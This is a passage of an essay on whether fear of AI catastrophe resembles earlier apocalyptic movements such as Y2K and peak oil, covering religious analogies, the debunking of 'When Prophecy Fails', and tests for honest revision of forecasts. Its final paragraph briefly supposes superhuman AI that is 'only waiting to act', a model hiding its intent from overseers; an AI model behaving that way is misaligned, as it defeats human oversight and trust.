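A belief that everyone's life is at stake could also lead somebody to violence. In September 2010 a man named James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in Maryland and demanded programmes about ending human population growth. The police shot him dead. In January 2025 a US Border Patrol agent died in a gunfight in Vermont involving two members of a small group that had broken away from the Bay Area rationalists. One of the two also died, and prosecutors charged the other with murder. The Associated Press has linked the group to six deaths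 in three states. The other victims included a landlord and a member's parents, and none of the outsiders who died worked on AI, so the case is better evidence about a tiny, isolated group than about fear of AI. Such cases are far too rare to show how a typical member of either movement behaves.

### Is fear of AI a religion?

Several scholars think these movements resemble one another because they are all versions of an old religious story. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most careful case in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which compares popular books by robotics and AI researchers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies. The prophecies describe a world divided between good and evil, while the researchers describe one divided between machine intelligence and the frail body. In both, people feel trapped in the present world, expect a new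 one to replace it soon, and hope to live there forever in purified bodies, which for Moravec and Kurzweil means copying one's mind into a machine.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to this intellectual world, extends the argument to AI safety. In a 2024 paper, Torres and Gebru trace the movement to earlier groups that wanted to transcend human biology. They argue that it has a heaven, in which trillions of digital people live happily among the stars, and a hell, in which a misaligned machine destroys that future. In their account, a small group of experts has to steer everyone towards the heaven.

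The rationalist community's habits lend some support to the comparison with religion. Engaged Dharma's *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), a reposted press article, describes the rationalists' campus in Berkeley as a "modern day temple", with a main building named after the game theorist Robert Aumann. About 78 percent of the rationalists surveyed were atheists, yet 22 percent had been to a "Secular Solstice", a winter gathering with songs and speeches that rationalists invented as a substitute for a religious holiday. Kaminski, a believer in peak oil, thinks it entirely fair to describe that movement as a religion and calls Kunstler's book its bible.

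In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot argues that warnings of an AI apocalypse have the same form as earlier apocalyptic warnings, and so matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

This doesn't follow, because a likeness to religion would count against the warnings only if false warnings took a religious form more often than true ones. Y2K is a counterexample. It attracted preachers who expected the Antichrist, but an official in 1997 who followed Thelot's rule would have ignored a fault that needed repairing.

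The likeness helps us judge people's testimony. If someone believes in the danger because the story gives his life a purpose, his confidence is weak evidence about AI, although his arguments may still be good. James Hughes, in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, proposes using the religious pattern as a list of biases to check for, such as fatalism and a habit of over- or underestimating risks. His essay appeared in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, so the movement has had this warning since 2008. The same biases can affect optimists. Geraci's main subjects expected a machine paradise, and if the religious pattern is a reason to doubt fears about AI, it is also a reason to doubt that hope.

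### *When Prophecy Fails*

Critics often expect believers in a failed forecast to become more fervent. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group near Chicago that had formed around Dorothy Martin, who said beings from another planet had told her that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that a flying saucer would rescue the believers. Neither the flood nor the saucer came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that the group's faith had saved the world, and members who had avoided publicity began telephoning newspapers.

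The psychologists explained this with Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that contradict each other. A believer who has given up a job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit the mistake, and persuading other people to believe the prophecy can make it feel true again. The psychologists expected believers to react this way only when they were deeply convinced, had made sacrifices that were hard to undo, faced a failure they couldn't deny, and had the support of fellow believers.

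Thomas Kelly attacked the story in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), after reading Festinger's newly opened papers. He found that the group had tried to win converts well before the flood was due, and that most members soon gave up both the belief and the effort to spread it. Martin herself did not give up, and published messages from space beings for decades under another name. Kelly also found that an observer had invented psychic messages, and that Riecken, whom the group treated as a spiritual authority, had helped bring about the events that the book reports. Because the researchers steered the group, the case can't show what believers do when left alone.

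An early attempt to repeat the finding had already failed. In 1960 about a hundred members of an American church spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. The psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported that the members came out with their faith intact but made no effort to convert anyone.

People often keep a belief after its prediction fails, but there is little evidence that they typically start preaching it harder. The earlier movements fit this pattern. In 2009 the Ehrlichs wrote that the most serious flaw in *The Population Bomb* may have been that it was "much too optimistic". A year after the date change, Salon's *Bunker fever* (2001) found believers who blamed the Y2K bug for pipeline explosions and California's power shortages. Jan Nickerson, a consultant who had given up her work to create a Y2K card game, said Y2K had turned out to be less like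 an ice storm than a flood, with the water still seeping out.

Others changed their minds before 2000. De Jager did so nine months ahead, and Religion News Service's *Christian conservatives reconsider Y2K disaster warnings* (1999) reported in October that some of the preachers were having second thoughts. Salon interviewed people who still believed, so its interviews left out those who had changed their minds.

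The best-known figure about disappointed peakists has the same problem. When Schneider-Mayerson sent out a new questionnaire in July 2013, after the shale boom had begun, only 10 percent of those who replied had reconsidered. People who had lost interest were less likely to reply, so the true share was probably higher. Oil was also still expensive, and American production had not yet passed its old record, so peakists could reasonably think the question was still open. Most of the other respondents had moved their fears to climate change, Bello reports. Energy Bulletin, one of the movement's main websites, similarly drifted into general environmentalism after it was taken over and renamed, according to Resilience's *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed*.

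### Revising a forecast or rescuing it

Critics can liken each change to the AI timelines to a prophet moving the date of a prophecy. Festinger's theory about failed prophecies wouldn't yet apply, even if it were sound, because the forecasters gave probabilities and no outcome so far has flatly contradicted them. But a forecaster could still keep revising a failing forecast without admitting that it was failing.

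A forecaster can keep pushing back her predicted date without being inconsistent. Suppose she thinks an event has a 10 percent chance of happening each year. She will always say it is as likely as not to happen within about six and a half years, so her date moves back as time passes. A better test is the probability she gives for a fixed deadline, such as "before 2030". If she is consistent, that probability will fall with each year the event doesn't happen, unless new evidence raises it.

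A failed deadline should also reduce confidence in the danger itself. If someone gives a probability c that a catastrophe is coming at all, and expects a share d of that danger to have arrived by now, then after a quiet period the probability should be

c(1 − d) ÷ (1 − cd)

A Y2K believer who was 90 percent sure of a collapse, and who thought 95 percent of the danger would come in January 2000, should have been only 31 percent sure by February if January passed without one. Nickerson could reasonably have stayed somewhat concerned about slow damage, but not just as concerned as before about a different kind of damage.

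There is a test for overreaction too. In a 2021 paper, the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much a rational person's probability should move before the answer is known. If it starts at p, and we square each change and add the squares together, the total should on average equal

p(1 − p)

For a forecast that starts at 20 percent, the squared changes should add up to 0.16 on average. A forecaster who moved his estimate up or down by ten percentage points every month for three years would reach 0.36, which suggests that he was responding to noise. A single forecast can exceed the average by chance, so the test needs many forecasts.

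Three criteria give a reasonable way to tell a real revision of a forecast from an attempt to save it from being proved wrong. The forecaster should say in advance what would change the forecast, the changes should not all go in a predictable direction, and the new version should be one that could turn out to be wrong.

| Response | Said in advance what would change it | Moved in both directions | New version can fail |
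|---|---|---|---|
| Nickerson's slow Y2K "flood" | no | no | hardly, since any later breakdown could count |
| Peakists who turned to climate change | no | no | yes, but it is a different forecast |
| Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for superhuman AI | partly, through published models | yes | yes, within a few years |
| "Superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone" | mostly no | little sign of it | only if somebody builds one |

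The changes to AI timelines therefore look much more like revisions in response to evidence than attempts to rescue a failed prediction. Forecasters can still fool themselves when they choose which evidence to put into a model, and people who work full time in the movement have their livelihoods as well as their pride at stake if the danger turns out to be small.

The same test applies to forecasts of catastrophe, not just to forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose that by 2032 superhuman AI researchers have worked in several companies for three years and nobody has lost control of one. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, and expected most of the danger in those first years, should then give a much lower number. If he still gave 50 percent, saying that the machines were only waiting to act, he would be doing what Nickerson did with her flood.
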